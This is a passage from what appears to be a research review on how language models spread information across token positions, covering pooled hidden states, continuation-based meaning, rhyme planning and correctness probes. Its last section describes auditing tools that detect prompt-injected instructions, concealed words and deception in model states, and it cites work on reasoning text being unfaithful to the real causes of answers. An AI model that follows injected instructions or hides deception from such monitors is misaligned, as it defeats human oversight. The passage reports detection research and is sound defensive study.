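The study's other experiment tests whether the model uses these positions. The researchers ran the model on two versions of a question with different correct answers, such as one about vasoconstrictor agents and one about bronchoconstrictor agents. They copied states from one run into the other and measured how far the preference between the two answers moved back. In the first ten layers, the effect was largest at tokens in the middle of the class name and much smaller at its final token. Earlier research on factual recall had found the strongest effect at the final token of the subject. Here the class names differ in their earlier tokens but often share a final word like "agents", so copying the final token's early-layer state changes little.

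The drug classes are still a clear example of content divided between positions, because a class name consists of several tokens and only some of them distinguish it from its opposite. But this isn't evidence that the model's knowledge about the drugs is divided in the same way. The drug classes also show why the effect of pooling a prompt depends on the property. When a particular word carries the property, the sum includes that word wherever it occurs. But if the property depends on how later words change the meaning of earlier ones, as with the cranes, the early states can't reflect it and they dilute the average.

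### Meaning as a set of possible continuations

*Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models* (Liu, Trager and colleagues, 2023) represents the meaning of a text by the probabilities a model gives to everything that could follow it. Two texts have the same meaning for the model if it gives each possible continuation the same probability after both. The method doesn't read hidden states, and it needs no special prompt or further training.

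Let t be a continuation with the tokens a_1 to a_m. Its score after a text s is

M_s(t) = [P(a_1 | s) × P(a_2 | s, a_1) × … × P(a_m | s, a_1, …, a_(m−1))]^(1/m)

which is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens. The exponent 1/m keeps long continuations from getting tiny scores merely because they are long. The distance between two texts u and v is the average of |log M_u(t) − log M_v(t)| over continuations drawn equally from both. Nobody can list all the continuations of a text, so the researchers estimate this average from a sample:

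1. Generate 20 continuations after u and 20 after v, each up to 20 tokens long.
2. Compute the score of all 40 continuations after u and again after v.
3. For each continuation, take the absolute difference between the logarithms of its two scores, then average the 40 differences.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with the sentences "A man is playing a flute" and "A dog is barking at a fly". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the method samples one two-token continuation from each. After the flute sentence, the model gives the tokens of "He smiles" probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, so the score is √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2. The other scores work the same way:

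| Continuation | Sampled after | Score after flute sentence | Score after dog sentence | Difference of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "He smiles" | Flute sentence | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.39 |
| "It growls" | Dog sentence | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.79 |

The distance is the average of the last column, 1.59. For the flute sentence and a paraphrase of it, the scores might be 0.20 and 0.16 for one continuation and 0.20 and 0.25 for the other. Both differences would be 0.22, so the distance would also be 0.22.

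Scoring every continuation after both texts is essential to the method. A simpler approach is to measure how likely v is as a continuation of u, but a sentence is rarely followed by its own paraphrase. On seven sets of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, using the open model Falcon-7B, the simpler approach had an average rank correlation of 47.5 (out of 100) with the ratings, compared with 65.7 for the method of Liu and colleagues.

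Two other baselines did much worse, with 22.4 for the "last token" and 24.5 for the "mean token". Both use next-token probabilities rather than hidden states. The "last token" baseline compares the model's probabilities for the token that follows each sentence, and the "mean token" baseline averages next-token probabilities over all positions in the sentence. The token after a full stop is often a common word like "The", whatever the sentence was about, so its probabilities carry little information about the sentence's meaning. The hidden state that produced them may hold much more, so the low scores are not evidence against averaging hidden states or using only the last one.

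In the same study, a single hidden state did just as well when the model was prompted for a summary. Liu and colleagues told LLaMA-13B to express each sentence in one word, then read the hidden state at the last position, which gave an average of 65.6. Their own method averaged 65.3 with the same model and no prompt. Adding a short phrase to the sentences before sampling raised that average to 77.8, so the prompt matters a great deal for both approaches.

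Probabilities over continuations can also express one-way relations between texts, which the cosine between two vectors can't because it is the same in both directions. For example, "Cody, the neighbor's dog, is barking" implies that a dog is barking, but not the reverse. Liu and colleagues take the smaller of the two texts' scores for each continuation to represent what the texts have in common, then predict that the text closer to this common part is the more general one. On pairs where one sentence implies the other, their method identified the right direction well above chance, though far from always.

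### Two different claims about spreading

Wang and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues' study to support the view that meaning is distributed over a trajectory rather than held in one hidden state. However, Liu and colleagues describe the meaning of a text as distributed over many possible continuations, most of which the model never writes, whereas Wang and colleagues describe it as distributed over the positions of a single continuation that the model has written.

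Information can be spread over possible continuations without being spread over positions, and vice versa. If a model has to answer a question with one token and gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, nothing can be spread over positions because each continuation has only one, but a single sampled answer doesn't reveal the 0.7. When a model recites a poem it has memorized, there is practically only one continuation, but its content extends over hundreds of positions.

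The claims also concern different moments. All 20 continuations of a sentence start from the same stored keys and values and the same final hidden state, so any information they reveal about the sentence was already in the model before it generated the first token. Sampling lets researchers compare that information, but it can't show how the information is arranged over positions afterwards, or whether any one later state holds all of it.

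Wang and colleagues' experiment, which mixed three separate runs for each caption, comes closest to connecting the two claims. Comparing, on the same captions, the gain from mixing runs with the gain from mixing segments of one run would show how much of the improvement requires more than one continuation.

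## Whether averaged states reflect the model or its text

The average over a continuation aligns better with the photographs than the average over the caption, but the continuation also contains words that the caption lacks, such as "Dublin" and "gas". Anyone can read those words without looking inside the model. If the averaged states mostly summarize the words, the average may still be a good text embedding, but it is weak evidence about the model's internal state. This objection applies most directly to the final layer, because the model uses that layer's states only to choose the next token.

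### What an average of final-layer states contains

The model's score for a vocabulary token, like a linear probe's score, is linear in the hidden state. The averaged state therefore gives each token its average score over the continuation. Suppose "chimney" scores 4, 6 and 2 at three positions, and some other word scores higher each time. The model never writes "chimney", but the averaged state still gives it a score of 4. Since a vocabulary has far more tokens than a hidden state has components, the average scores normally determine the averaged state completely.

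In the final layer, the average amounts to a list of how strongly the model favoured each word. Most of the words it wrote will rank high on that list. *A Text is Worth Several Tokens* (2024) similarly reports that text embeddings from language models align with a text's key words when mapped onto the vocabulary. But the list also covers words the model nearly wrote, which don't appear in the text.

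Anyone with the same model can recover even the near misses by re-embedding the prompt and the continuation, so the average holds nothing beyond what follows from the prompt, the text and the model's weights. It is still unknown how much of the alignment could be recovered from the same text using a different language model or a simple word count.

### Cues to see or hear

Wang and colleagues (*Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, 2025) kept each caption fixed and changed what the model wrote about it. They gave Qwen3-32B each caption with an instruction to imagine seeing it, an instruction to imagine hearing it, or neither, and had it write 128 tokens. The reference encoders were DINOv2 for 1,024 captioned images and BEATs, which encodes natural sounds, for 975 captioned audio clips. Because the study averaged over layers as well as positions, its vectors were not purely next-word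 states.

Each cue shifted the generated states towards the matching encoder, but when the states came from a single pass over the prompt, adding a cue lowered alignment compared with no cue. The instruction came before the caption, so causal masking still allowed the caption's states to reflect it. Evidently the cue works mainly by changing what happens during generation.

Generation changes both the model's states and its words, so either could explain the change in alignment. The effect of length is consistent with the words being the cause, since alignment rose as the model described the scene and could fall when the text drifted off the subject. At 256 tokens, even the wrong cue could produce higher alignment than no cue. Wang and colleagues point out that many sounds, such as barking, have visible sources, so a description of a dog also helps to place its bark.

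They then edited the words directly by having Qwen3-32B rewrite its own 256-token continuations without sensory language, and alignment with both encoders dropped significantly. When the model rewrote visual descriptions as descriptions of sound, the text aligned better with the audio encoder and worse with the image encoder. Rewriting descriptions of sound as visual ones had the opposite effect.

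These results strongly favour the view that averaged states reflect the text rather than the model. The prompt asking for a rewrite includes the original passage. If the researchers read the states while the model was rewriting, as they did elsewhere in the study, the model still had the sensory details in its prompt, but leaving them out of the new text lowered the score.

However, removing the sensory words also removed other information. In one example, the model had described a baseball catcher crouching behind the plate in a helmet, chest protector and knee pads. The rewritten version mentions an individual "located behind a designated area, wearing protective equipment", which no longer identifies the person as a catcher. The drop in alignment could come from losing either the sensory language or this other information.

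Another control tested whether any visual vocabulary would raise the score. The researchers took ten random attributes from a list of 45,092 that people had used to describe objects in photographs and added them to each caption. Alignment fell, and it fell further when the random words replaced the caption. So a model can't gain alignment just by writing "red" and "shiny" more often. This result is still consistent with the text-only objection, which is that suitable words raise the score.

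One failure shows how closely the averages can follow the generated text. For the caption "MOLA map of Suess", the model without a cue correctly wrote that MOLA was a laser instrument that mapped Mars, and the caption's nearest neighbours included other images of Mars. When instructed to see, the model speculated about Narnia and Dr. Seuss instead, and the neighbours had no clear connection to Martian maps. The first run shows that the model had learned what MOLA was, but this evidently had little effect on the average when the model wrote about something else.

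Wang and colleagues also considered whether the cue only primes the last layer to produce visual or auditory words. When they computed alignment separately for each layer, the cues had an effect throughout the network. This is evidence against a change limited to the output, but it doesn't settle whether the states reflect the text, because middle layers also process every word the model has written.

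The same caution applies to their finding that the two cues become easier to tell apart in larger models. They drew a line from the average state under one cue to the average under the other and measured where each state fell along it. For the image captions, this separated the cues with an AUROC of 0.92 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.97 in the 32-billion-parameter one. But continuations often begin by repeating that the user wants to know what something would "look like" or "sound like", so counting those words might separate the cues just as well.

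### The phases of a continuation

The 2026 study offers evidence that is harder to explain by the words already written. Wang and colleagues matched the four phases in Qwen3-14B's single-position scores to the content of the text:

| Phase | Typical content in the Poolbeg example |
|---|---|
| Preamble | "Okay, the user wants" |
| Repetition of the prompt | The station and its closure |
| Recall | A power station in Dublin, probably gas-fired |
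| Response to the caption | What the closed station looks like |

The wording varies between runs, but the sequence produces similar curves. Alignment generally rises as the text becomes more specific to the caption, as one would expect if the states simply followed the text. But alignment also changes sharply at stock phrases unrelated to the scene. The researchers interpret these changes as transitions in the model's internal state, and compare them with reports that words such as "Wait" mark jumps in information about the correct answer.

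To test this, they turned off the model's written reasoning, so that it began its answer with a sentence about visualizing the station. They then put the phrase "Let me recall what I know" before that answer. The phrase is the same for all 1,024 captions and describes none of them, but alignment rose sharply at its tokens, before the model had described any of the scene.

The phrase's six words can't produce this rise on their own, because a vector that depended only on them would be identical for every caption and could not reflect any similarity between photographs. The states at the phrase must therefore carry information from the caption, which reaches them through attention. This is the clearest evidence in either study that a generated position can hold more than the words generated so far.

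The experiment rules out a summary of past words as the explanation for the score, but it is weaker evidence that the model retrieves what it knows about a scene. A final-layer state reflects the next word as well as the last one, and the words after "what I know" are likely to concern the caption's subject. The state just before the model writes "Poolbeg" or "power" would differ from the state just before it writes "beetle", and those differences alone could raise the score.

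A comparison phrase that leads towards the subject without prompting the model for stored facts, such as "Let me write about this topic", would help to separate recall from prediction. If it produced the same spike, the word "recall" would have no special role. The published experiment compares the injected phrase only with the rest of the continuation. It also measures the spike at individual positions, so it doesn't show how much the phrase improves the average over all positions.

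### One model reading another model's text

If the phases belonged to the text, they should appear whichever model reads it. Wang and colleagues generated continuations with Qwen3-14B and OLMo3-7B-Think, a smaller open model, and ran each set through both models:

| Model that read the text | Text written by Qwen3-14B | Text written by OLMo3 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Clear phases; the running average keeps improving | The phases vanish; the running average improves, then declines |
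| OLMo3 | The phases vanish; alignment is higher than for OLMo3's own text | Averaging improves alignment |

The top row shows that the phases in Qwen3-14B's states depend on the text it reads. The left column shows that phases also depend on which model reads the text, since the same Qwen3-14B text produces them in one model's states but not in the other's. Wang and colleagues conclude that the phases depend on how a model processes its own generated tokens.

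OLMo3, however, aligned better when reading Qwen3-14B's text than when reading its own. This is evidence against a special connection between a model's internal state and the text it generates. The researchers suggest that the stronger model's text reflects the scenes better, which is what the text-only objection predicts.

In their Poolbeg example, OLMo3 wrote that the station was probably in Canada, near Toronto, whereas Qwen3-14B correctly placed it in Dublin. They suggest that alignment declined in Qwen3-14B because later parts of OLMo3's text conflicted with what Qwen3-14B had learned. Averaging improved OLMo3's states on the same text, so errors in the text alone would not fully explain the decline.

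But the example doesn't explain the decline very well. DINOv2 compares photographs by appearance, and a power station near Toronto would probably look much like one in Dublin. Placing the station in the wrong country should do little harm to the average unless the error leads the model to write about the wrong kind of building. The decline is also an average over 1,024 captions, so one example can't show how many continuations contained such errors. Comparing captions that OLMo3 described correctly with those it got wrong would test the explanation, although each group would need enough captions for a stable score.

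Further tests undermine the claim that the phases require a model to read its own text. When the researchers compared Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B as readers, the curves and phases were very similar, and mainly the overall level of alignment changed. A model can evidently show the phases in text written by another model, provided the two are closely related. Re-embedding would suggest this result, because a network computes its states from the tokens it receives and has no separate record of who wrote them.

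When gpt-oss-20B processed Qwen3-14B's text, by contrast, the curves changed substantially and averaging no longer improved alignment steadily. Wang and colleagues suggest that gpt-oss-20B is a stronger model and represents the text differently. The benefit of averaging over the same words varies with the model that processes them, so it can't come from the words alone.

Next-word prediction may explain part of this pattern. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B write in similar ways, so they probably predict similar words at each point. OLMo3 and gpt-oss-20B may predict something else after "Okay, the user wants", and their final-layer states would then differ. This can't be the whole explanation, because any capable model should predict a caption's words when the caption is repeated. Still, repeating the test in middle layers, which are less specialized for the next word, would show whether the phases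 reflect more than each model's predictions about style.

### Shuffling the words before reading them

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues shuffled the generated tokens before running them through the model again. The model therefore had to compute new states for the jumbled text, whereas the earlier control only shuffled states that had already been computed. In the jumbled text, "Dublin" may come before "power", and the two halves of a word may be far apart.

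Alignment fell after shuffling but stayed above chance. The researchers conclude that the semantic information is spread over many tokens and does not depend entirely on their order. A critic could argue that the result reflects only which words the text contains. A shuffled continuation that contains "station", "Dublin" and "gas" still has a recognizable subject, and most of the broad categories that DINOv2 distinguishes would still be identifiable.

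The drop shows that alignment depends on more than which words are present, since both versions contain the same tokens. It may overstate the importance of order, though. Randomly ordered text is rare in training data, so some of the loss could come from states that are unusual in every respect. If the caption stayed in front of the jumbled tokens, some of the remaining alignment could also come from the caption rather than the generated words.

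A simpler baseline, the average of the 128 generated tokens' embeddings before the first layer, would avoid both complications. This average depends on which tokens were generated, but not on their order or context, or directly on the caption. Comparing its alignment with the 0.41 of the averaged final-layer states would show how much the rest of the network adds to the words.

### The missing text embedding

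The more demanding baseline is a text embedding of the continuation. A separate encoder, trained to place similar texts close together, would read the 128 tokens Qwen3-14B wrote, and researchers would compare its vectors with DINOv2's in the usual way. Neither study by Wang and colleagues includes this test. Using OLMo3 and gpt-oss-20B as readers comes close, but these models generate text, and nobody trained them to produce good embeddings.

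Such an encoder could score well. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) paired two text-embedding models with the vision models DINOv2 and DINOv3. On two sets of photographs with captions written by people, the overlap between the text and vision models' ten nearest neighbours exceeded 0.3, which was higher than for CLIP and SigLIP 2, which learned from images and captions together. The comparison used the best pair of layers for the separate encoders, so the figures can't be compared directly with those of the other 2026 study.

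Herbst and colleagues also show that adding detail to a text can raise the alignment score even if the model generates nothing. They had Qwen3-8B shorten long descriptions of photographs to between 75 and 10 percent of their length. One description covers a teddy bear's hat, bow, paws, nose and eyes, and the objects around it; the shortest version keeps little more than the bear, its clothes and the main objects. The photographs stayed the same, and shorter descriptions gave lower alignment. A continuation that adds relevant details to a short caption should therefore raise alignment for any competent model that reads it.

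*Dynamic Reflections* (2025) found that alignment for videos also depended strongly on how many frames the video encoder received and how many captions the text encoder received, even though the language model generated no text. A formula based on these two numbers accounted for 98 percent of the variation in scores with one visual encoder and more than 99 percent with DINOv2.

Peng and colleagues ran almost exactly the missing comparison, but on other tasks. They had language models answer a question about each text, such as which emotion it expressed. They then compared averaging the model's own states over the answer with giving only the written answer to a separate encoder, E5-large-v2. In all three language models they tested, the encoder did better than every way of reading the final-layer states directly. Sampling several answers and averaging their embeddings improved the results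 further.

The written answers added information. E5 averaged 26.8 across three tests when given the original texts and no question, and 41.8 when given answers from a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model instead. Most of the gain came from a test that contrasts intent and emotion, where the score rose from 30.2 to 79.3. The score for sorting news articles by topic and location fell from 50.1 to 29.4, so short answers can also leave out information a task needs.

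This is the best available evidence for the text-only objection, but the comparison is uneven because E5, unlike Llama, had been trained to produce vectors whose similarities are meaningful. The hidden states may have contained everything in E5's vectors in a form that cosine similarity could not reveal. In Peng and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama model, the state that predicts the first word outperformed the separate encoder. That state precedes the whole answer, so it can't be a summary of words already generated.

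### Readers that did not write the text

Research on hallucinations offers a fairer comparison, because researchers can train similar probes on the states of the model that wrote the text and of another model. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, probed only another model. This "observer" reads source passages, a question and a finished answer, and a linear probe on its states predicts whether the answer contains claims that the passages don't support. On 2,700 answers written by six other models, the AUROC was between 0.879 and 0.894 for four observers.

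They averaged the observer's states over the positions of the answer. On 5,000 training answers, this gave an AUROC of 0.733 to 0.803, compared with 0.632 to 0.703 for the second-to-last token. Averaging was better in all 28 combinations of observer and layer. Averaging therefore helps even in models that only read text they did not write, so its advantage, at least for this task, does not require access to the writer.

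Rathmayr and colleagues didn't train a probe on the writers' own states, so their study can't show whether those contain more information than a reader's. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) compared the two in *External Observers May See More Clearly*. They trained classifiers to find the token at which a hallucination begins, using the states of either Mistral-7B, which wrote the answers, or SmolLM2, a model about a quarter of its size that only read them. They measured precision averaged over all levels of recall, on which random guessing would score 0.005.

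The best classifier on the smaller reader's states scored 0.242, and the best one on the writer's states scored 0.221. With the simplest classifier, the writer's states scored higher, at 0.172 against 0.130. The test contained only 57 such tokens and the researchers ran it with one random seed, so these differences are too uncertain to rank the two models. But the scores show no large advantage for the writer's states.

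*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports an even less favourable result for internal states. Linear probes on the internal states of the models that wrote the text reached an AUROC of 0.543 to 0.574, and probes that also followed the sequence of tokens reached 0.631 to 0.637. A method using 33 features that require no access to the models' internals reached 0.770 to 0.833. The low probe scores may be due more to the probes or the labels than to the states, since Gupta and Buscaldi's simplest classifier found hallucination onsets in SmolLM2's own text with an AUROC of 0.90.

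The main opposing result comes from a different task, predicting from a model's written reasoning whether its final answer will be unsafe. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) found that a linear probe on the hidden states clearly outperformed people, capable language models and text classifiers that had only the reasoning text. They argue that the text is often unfaithful to what leads to the answer, and that the hidden states are more reliable.

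Part of that advantage could come from using hidden states at all, whichever model they belong to. When Rathmayr and colleagues asked an observer model directly whether an answer was unsupported, its AUROC was at least 0.166 lower than that of a probe on the same observer's states. So a model's verdict can be a poor measure of what it extracts from a text. Attributing Chan and colleagues' result to the internal state of the model that wrote the reasoning would require a comparison with the same kind of probe on another model that reads the same reasoning.

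The choice of text for the baseline also matters. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that decide whether to act or abstain, compares probes with a word-count classifier that was given only the prompt. The probes were only slightly better than the classifier before the model reasoned and much better afterwards. The growing gap shows that generation added information about the decision, but some or all of that information may have been readable in the reasoning text itself.

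A fair baseline must also include the prompt, because a short output can leave out context that its hidden states retain. When an assistant searches, it normally writes a query that a separate encoder turns into a vector. *One Model Is Enough* (2026) instead uses the states that the assistant computes while writing the query, on the grounds that they encode the whole conversation. If a user has been asking about Cork and the query is only "opening hours", the states could still reflect the city. An outside encoder's vector could too, if the encoder received the conversation together with the query.

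The comparison for the 2026 study should therefore use a separate encoder that is given both the caption and the continuation, and measure what Qwen3-14B's average adds to the encoder's vectors. Suppose the encoder scored 0.45 against DINOv2 and Qwen3-14B's average scored 0.41. If the two scored 0.6 against each other, the best weighted sum of their similarity matrices would score about 0.48, so the model's states would add something missing from the encoder's vectors. If they scored 0.91 or more against each other, adding the model's states would not improve the score.

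## What a single position can hold

Wang and colleagues found no fixed position that matched the average, but they measured overall similarity and used one index for every text. Researchers looking for specific information, such as the next rhyme or whether an answer is correct, have found much of it in the state at one well-chosen position, including some about text the model has not yet written.

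### Words two tokens ahead

Causal masking prevents a hidden state from depending on later tokens, but the state can still contain predictions of them. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure how far ahead these predictions extend, using the open model GPT-J-6B. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model predicts "New" and then "York". The model doesn't need information about "York" in the hidden state at "in" to select "New", so the researchers tested whether that state contains the information anyway.

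The researchers' best method copies the state at the last token of a passage, in one layer, and inserts it at the end of an unrelated prompt in a second run. If the second run predicts the same words as the first, the copied state must have carried them. Instead of words, the unrelated prompt consisted of ten vectors trained to draw as much information as possible from the copied state. On 1,000 test passages, the second run predicted the token after next correctly more than 48 percent of the time in the best layer, compared with 20.1 percent for guessing it from the word before it. Accuracy for that token peaked in the middle layers, whereas the next token was easiest to read in the last layer.

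Three conditions made the test easier. The second run received the real next token, so it already had "New" when it predicted "York". The researchers kept only passages where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, and they drew the passages from the collection of text on which GPT-J had trained. The experiment shows that a state can hold some information about the next few words of a text the model is reading, which is much less than a plan for a sentence.

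### Rhymes at the end of a line

A rhyming couplet is a better test, because the last word of the second line has to rhyme with a word the model read much earlier. In 2025, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completed a couplet by rhyming "rabbit" with "grab it". Internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing these features and adding one for "green" changed the likely last word, but only when the researchers intervened at the newline. When they injected words this way in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70 percent of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied.

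The newline is part of the prompt, so in this case the last prompt position held content that the model used at the end of its continuation.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the same thing in the open model families Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. They trained linear probes to predict the last word of the second line, which came about eight tokens after the newline on average. On ordinary text, probes for the token eight positions ahead did no better than a baseline that used only token frequency. On couplets, the probes worked well at the last word of the first line and at the newline, but much less well at the later generated positions. The newline's largest advantage over the first generated position rose from 11 percentage points in the smallest Gemma-3 model to 38 points in the 27-billion-parameter one.

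The first generated position can attend to the newline, yet a probe finds less information about the rhyme there than at the newline. This would be expected if later positions look up the rhyme in the stored keys and values when they need it, instead of each keeping a copy.

Most of the models did not use the information that probes found at the newline. Ma and Rui ran each model on two first lines with different rhymes and replaced the state at one position with the state from the other run. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the newline state in layer 33 switched the rhyme in 63 percent of samples, though the 95 percent interval was wide (48 to 78) because they used only five pairs of prompts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the newline state almost never switched the rhyme, while replacing the state at the last word of the first line worked well in every layer. Gemma-3-27B was the only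 model they tested in which control of the rhyme moved to the newline, and five attention heads accounted for about 90 percent of that effect.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) changed the rhymes of many models with a simpler method, adding a vector to the hidden states. According to Ma and Rui, Maar and colleagues also located the effect at the last word of the line in most open models with up to 30 billion parameters. The rhyme can therefore be read at two neighbouring prompt positions, and models differ in which one matters. Probing alone would have suggested that all the large models plan at the newline.

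### How far ahead the prompt reaches

How much a model computes in advance also depends on the task. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small models of the size of the smallest GPT-3 and measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For two variables with values a and b, it is

I = Σ P(a, b) log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

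Hidden states have too many components for a direct estimate, so the researchers trained a network to compress each group of states into one of a limited number of codes. They then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together. They divided every result by the largest in the same experiment, so results can only be compared within an experiment. Unlike a probe, the method doesn't give an accuracy.

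One code summarized the model's computation over the prompt, and the other summarized the final-layer state from which the model selects a later token. For sentences from an artificial grammar, the information shared by the two codes fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. In another task, the model read a list of a network's links and then had to write a path between two of its nodes. For short paths, the prompt's states shared more information with the choice of the second intermediate node than with the choice of the first, as though the model worked backwards from the goal. They also contained 7.6 times as much information about a second correct path that the model did not write as about an incorrect path. For longer paths, this ratio fell to 1.45.

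These results concern the states at all prompt positions and in every layer but the last, so they don't show that any single position holds a plan. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues came closer to showing this in an eight-layer model trained on web text, where they compared the final position of the prompt with the 15 positions before it. Most of the information they recovered from the 16 positions about the next choice came from the final one. The other 15 added about 0.3 on the normalized scale, where 1 is the highest value in the experiment. Part of that 0.3 may come from the compression, since a coarse code for the final position leaves out details that the codes for the other positions may retain.

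### Forecasting whether an answer will be correct

If the last prompt position holds something about the coming text, it might also indicate whether that text will end in the right answer. Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which solved mathematics problems step by step. A small neural network read the state at the last prompt token and predicted success or failure. For comparison, they trained BERT, which had only the text. The table gives accuracy in percent on sets with equal numbers of successes and failures, where guessing would score 50:

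| Model and problems | BERT, prompt only | Probe, last prompt token | Probe, 10% of the solution | Probe, whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, algebra | 53.5 | 60.0 | 51.5 | 69.4 |
| Llama, olympiad | 69.1 | 76.4 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| Llama, school exams | 66.2 | 69.1 | 67.7 | 70.9 |
| Mistral, algebra | 60.1 | 64.7 | 54.4 | 80.2 |
| Mistral, olympiad | 68.8 | 71.8 | 71.7 | 75.9 |
| Mistral, school exams | 65.5 | 67.1 | 68.0 | 71.4 |

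Most of the probe's predictive accuracy can be achieved from the wording of the problem. The probe's advantage over BERT before generation ranges from 1.6 to 7.3 points. With 1,000 test problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the smaller advantages are weak evidence. The probe may also be detecting how hard the problem is for the model. That would help in deciding whether to trust an answer, but the probe could detect difficulty even if the model had not begun a solution.

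Low accuracy at a single position does not necessarily mean that the information is gone. In the fourth column, accuracy on the algebra problems fell by 8.5 and 10.3 points after the models had written a tenth of their solutions, then recovered by the 20 percent mark. The researchers cut each solution at a percentage of its length, so the last token before the cut could be anything, just like the 128th token of a caption's continuation. The information was probably still present but harder to read at that token.

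Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, chose positions by their role in the text instead. Reasoning models often write an answer and then try again, so the researchers divided the reasoning into chunks that each contained an intermediate answer, starting a new chunk where a paragraph included a word such as "wait" or "alternatively". For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a probe on the final-layer state at the last token of each chunk distinguished right from wrong intermediate answers with an AUROC of 0.82 on school problems, 0.84 on competition problems, 0.80 on harder competition problems and 0.67 on logic puzzles.

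These states come after the answer, so reading them evaluates the answer rather than forecasting it. To forecast it, Zhang and colleagues used the states at the ends of earlier paragraphs in the same chunk. Accuracy on the competition problems was 79 percent at the end of a chunk. It was 14 points lower a tenth of the way through, 10 points lower halfway and 5 points lower near the end. Earlier positions therefore already held much of the signal.

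The last state of a chunk is also used to predict the next token, which may well be "Wait". A probe on the final layer could therefore succeed partly by detecting that the model is about to recheck its answer.

Qian and colleagues reported at NeurIPS 2025 that information about the correct answer rises sharply at generated words such as "Hmm" and "Wait". These words are the same whether the answer is right or wrong, so the information has to reach them from elsewhere in the text, as it does with the fixed phrase "Let me recall what I know". A sharp rise at one position doesn't show that neighbouring positions hold no additional information.

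### The words that contain the answer

For the correctness of short factual answers, the best position seems to be the answer itself. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, let models answer questions freely, for example "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". They defined the exact answer tokens as those whose change would alter whether the response is correct, here "Hartford". In practice, another language model located them. The researchers trained linear probes on single positions and compared their AUROC at detecting errors:

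| Position read | Mistral, trivia | Mistral, pronouns | Mistral, maths | Llama, trivia | Llama, pronouns | Llama, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Last generated token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The exact answer token was best in all six cases, though by only two points on trivia with Llama. Across the response, the signal was strong right after the question, weakened as the model began to write, peaked at the answer and rose again towards the end. Every position in the table does much better than guessing, so it would be more precise to call the information about truthfulness widespread and strongest at the answer than to call it highly localized, as Orgad and colleagues do.

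In a later study, *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) investigated where the signal at the answer comes from. They blocked attention to the key words of the question in 12 models and checked whether the probe's verdict changed. They call the cases where it changed question-anchored and those where it hardly moved answer-anchored. Sorting cases this way guarantees some difference between the groups, so their other tests matter more. When they ran the answer through the model without the question, the probe's output shifted substantially for the question-anchored cases and stayed stable for the answer-anchored ones. Question-anchored answers were also correct more often and tended to concern better-known subjects.

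The truth signal at the same kind of position can therefore have different origins. In the answer-anchored cases, the answer's text alone is enough to produce the signal, and another model reading that text might produce a similar one. In the question-anchored cases, the state at "Hartford" depends on the prompt.

Luo and colleagues took the exact answer tokens from Orgad and colleagues rather than comparing positions again, and found similar patterns with other choices of token. Neither study compares the exact answer token with an average of hidden states over the response, which would be the most useful test of how far the information is spread.

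### Explaining single states in words

Each of these probes looks for one property chosen in advance. A natural language autoencoder instead turns a hidden state into a short paragraph of text. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina et al., 2026) uses this method to compare positions on a much larger scale, with 4.7 million explanations of single states.

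The autoencoder consists of two models. A verbalizer receives a hidden state h from one layer of the model under study and writes a paragraph about it. A reconstructor receives only the paragraph and produces a vector ĥ. Both first learn from explanations that a teacher model has written after reading the original text. The verbalizer then writes several candidate paragraphs for each state, and training favours those with a higher reward,

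r = −‖h − ĥ‖²

while the reconstructor learns to reduce the same error. A paragraph earns a high reward if it lets the reconstructor recover the state.

The verbalizer's reward drops very little when its explanation leaves out a property that occupies only a small component of the state, even if that property is important. A position may therefore still hold information that its explanation omits.

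Each explanation takes about 130 tokens to write, so it is impractical for an auditor to generate one for every position in a long conversation. To find out which positions are worth explaining, Torrielli and colleagues explained every position in four kinds of transcript from four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Another language model then judged each explanation in isolation for whether it revealed what the auditor was looking for.

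| Transcripts | What the auditor looks for | Positions that reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection | An instruction hidden in the input data | 13–25% |
| Taboo models | A word the model has learned to conceal | 16–30% |
| Liars' Bench | Deception | 1–2% |
| Tensor Trust | Obedience to an instruction in the input | 68–86% |

In the first three kinds, between about 1 and 30 percent of positions revealed the matter. Most other explanations described the local text. In one example, the explanation of the state at "of" in a film review described a quiz on films, while the explanation of the state at "instructions", thirty tokens later, described an order to ignore earlier directions. Positions inside a hidden instruction were 13 to 66 times as likely to reveal it as other positions in the same user message. The rate for Tensor Trust is high because the question was too loose. The prompts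 tell the model to guard an access code, and a model that obeys counts even when no one is attacking it.

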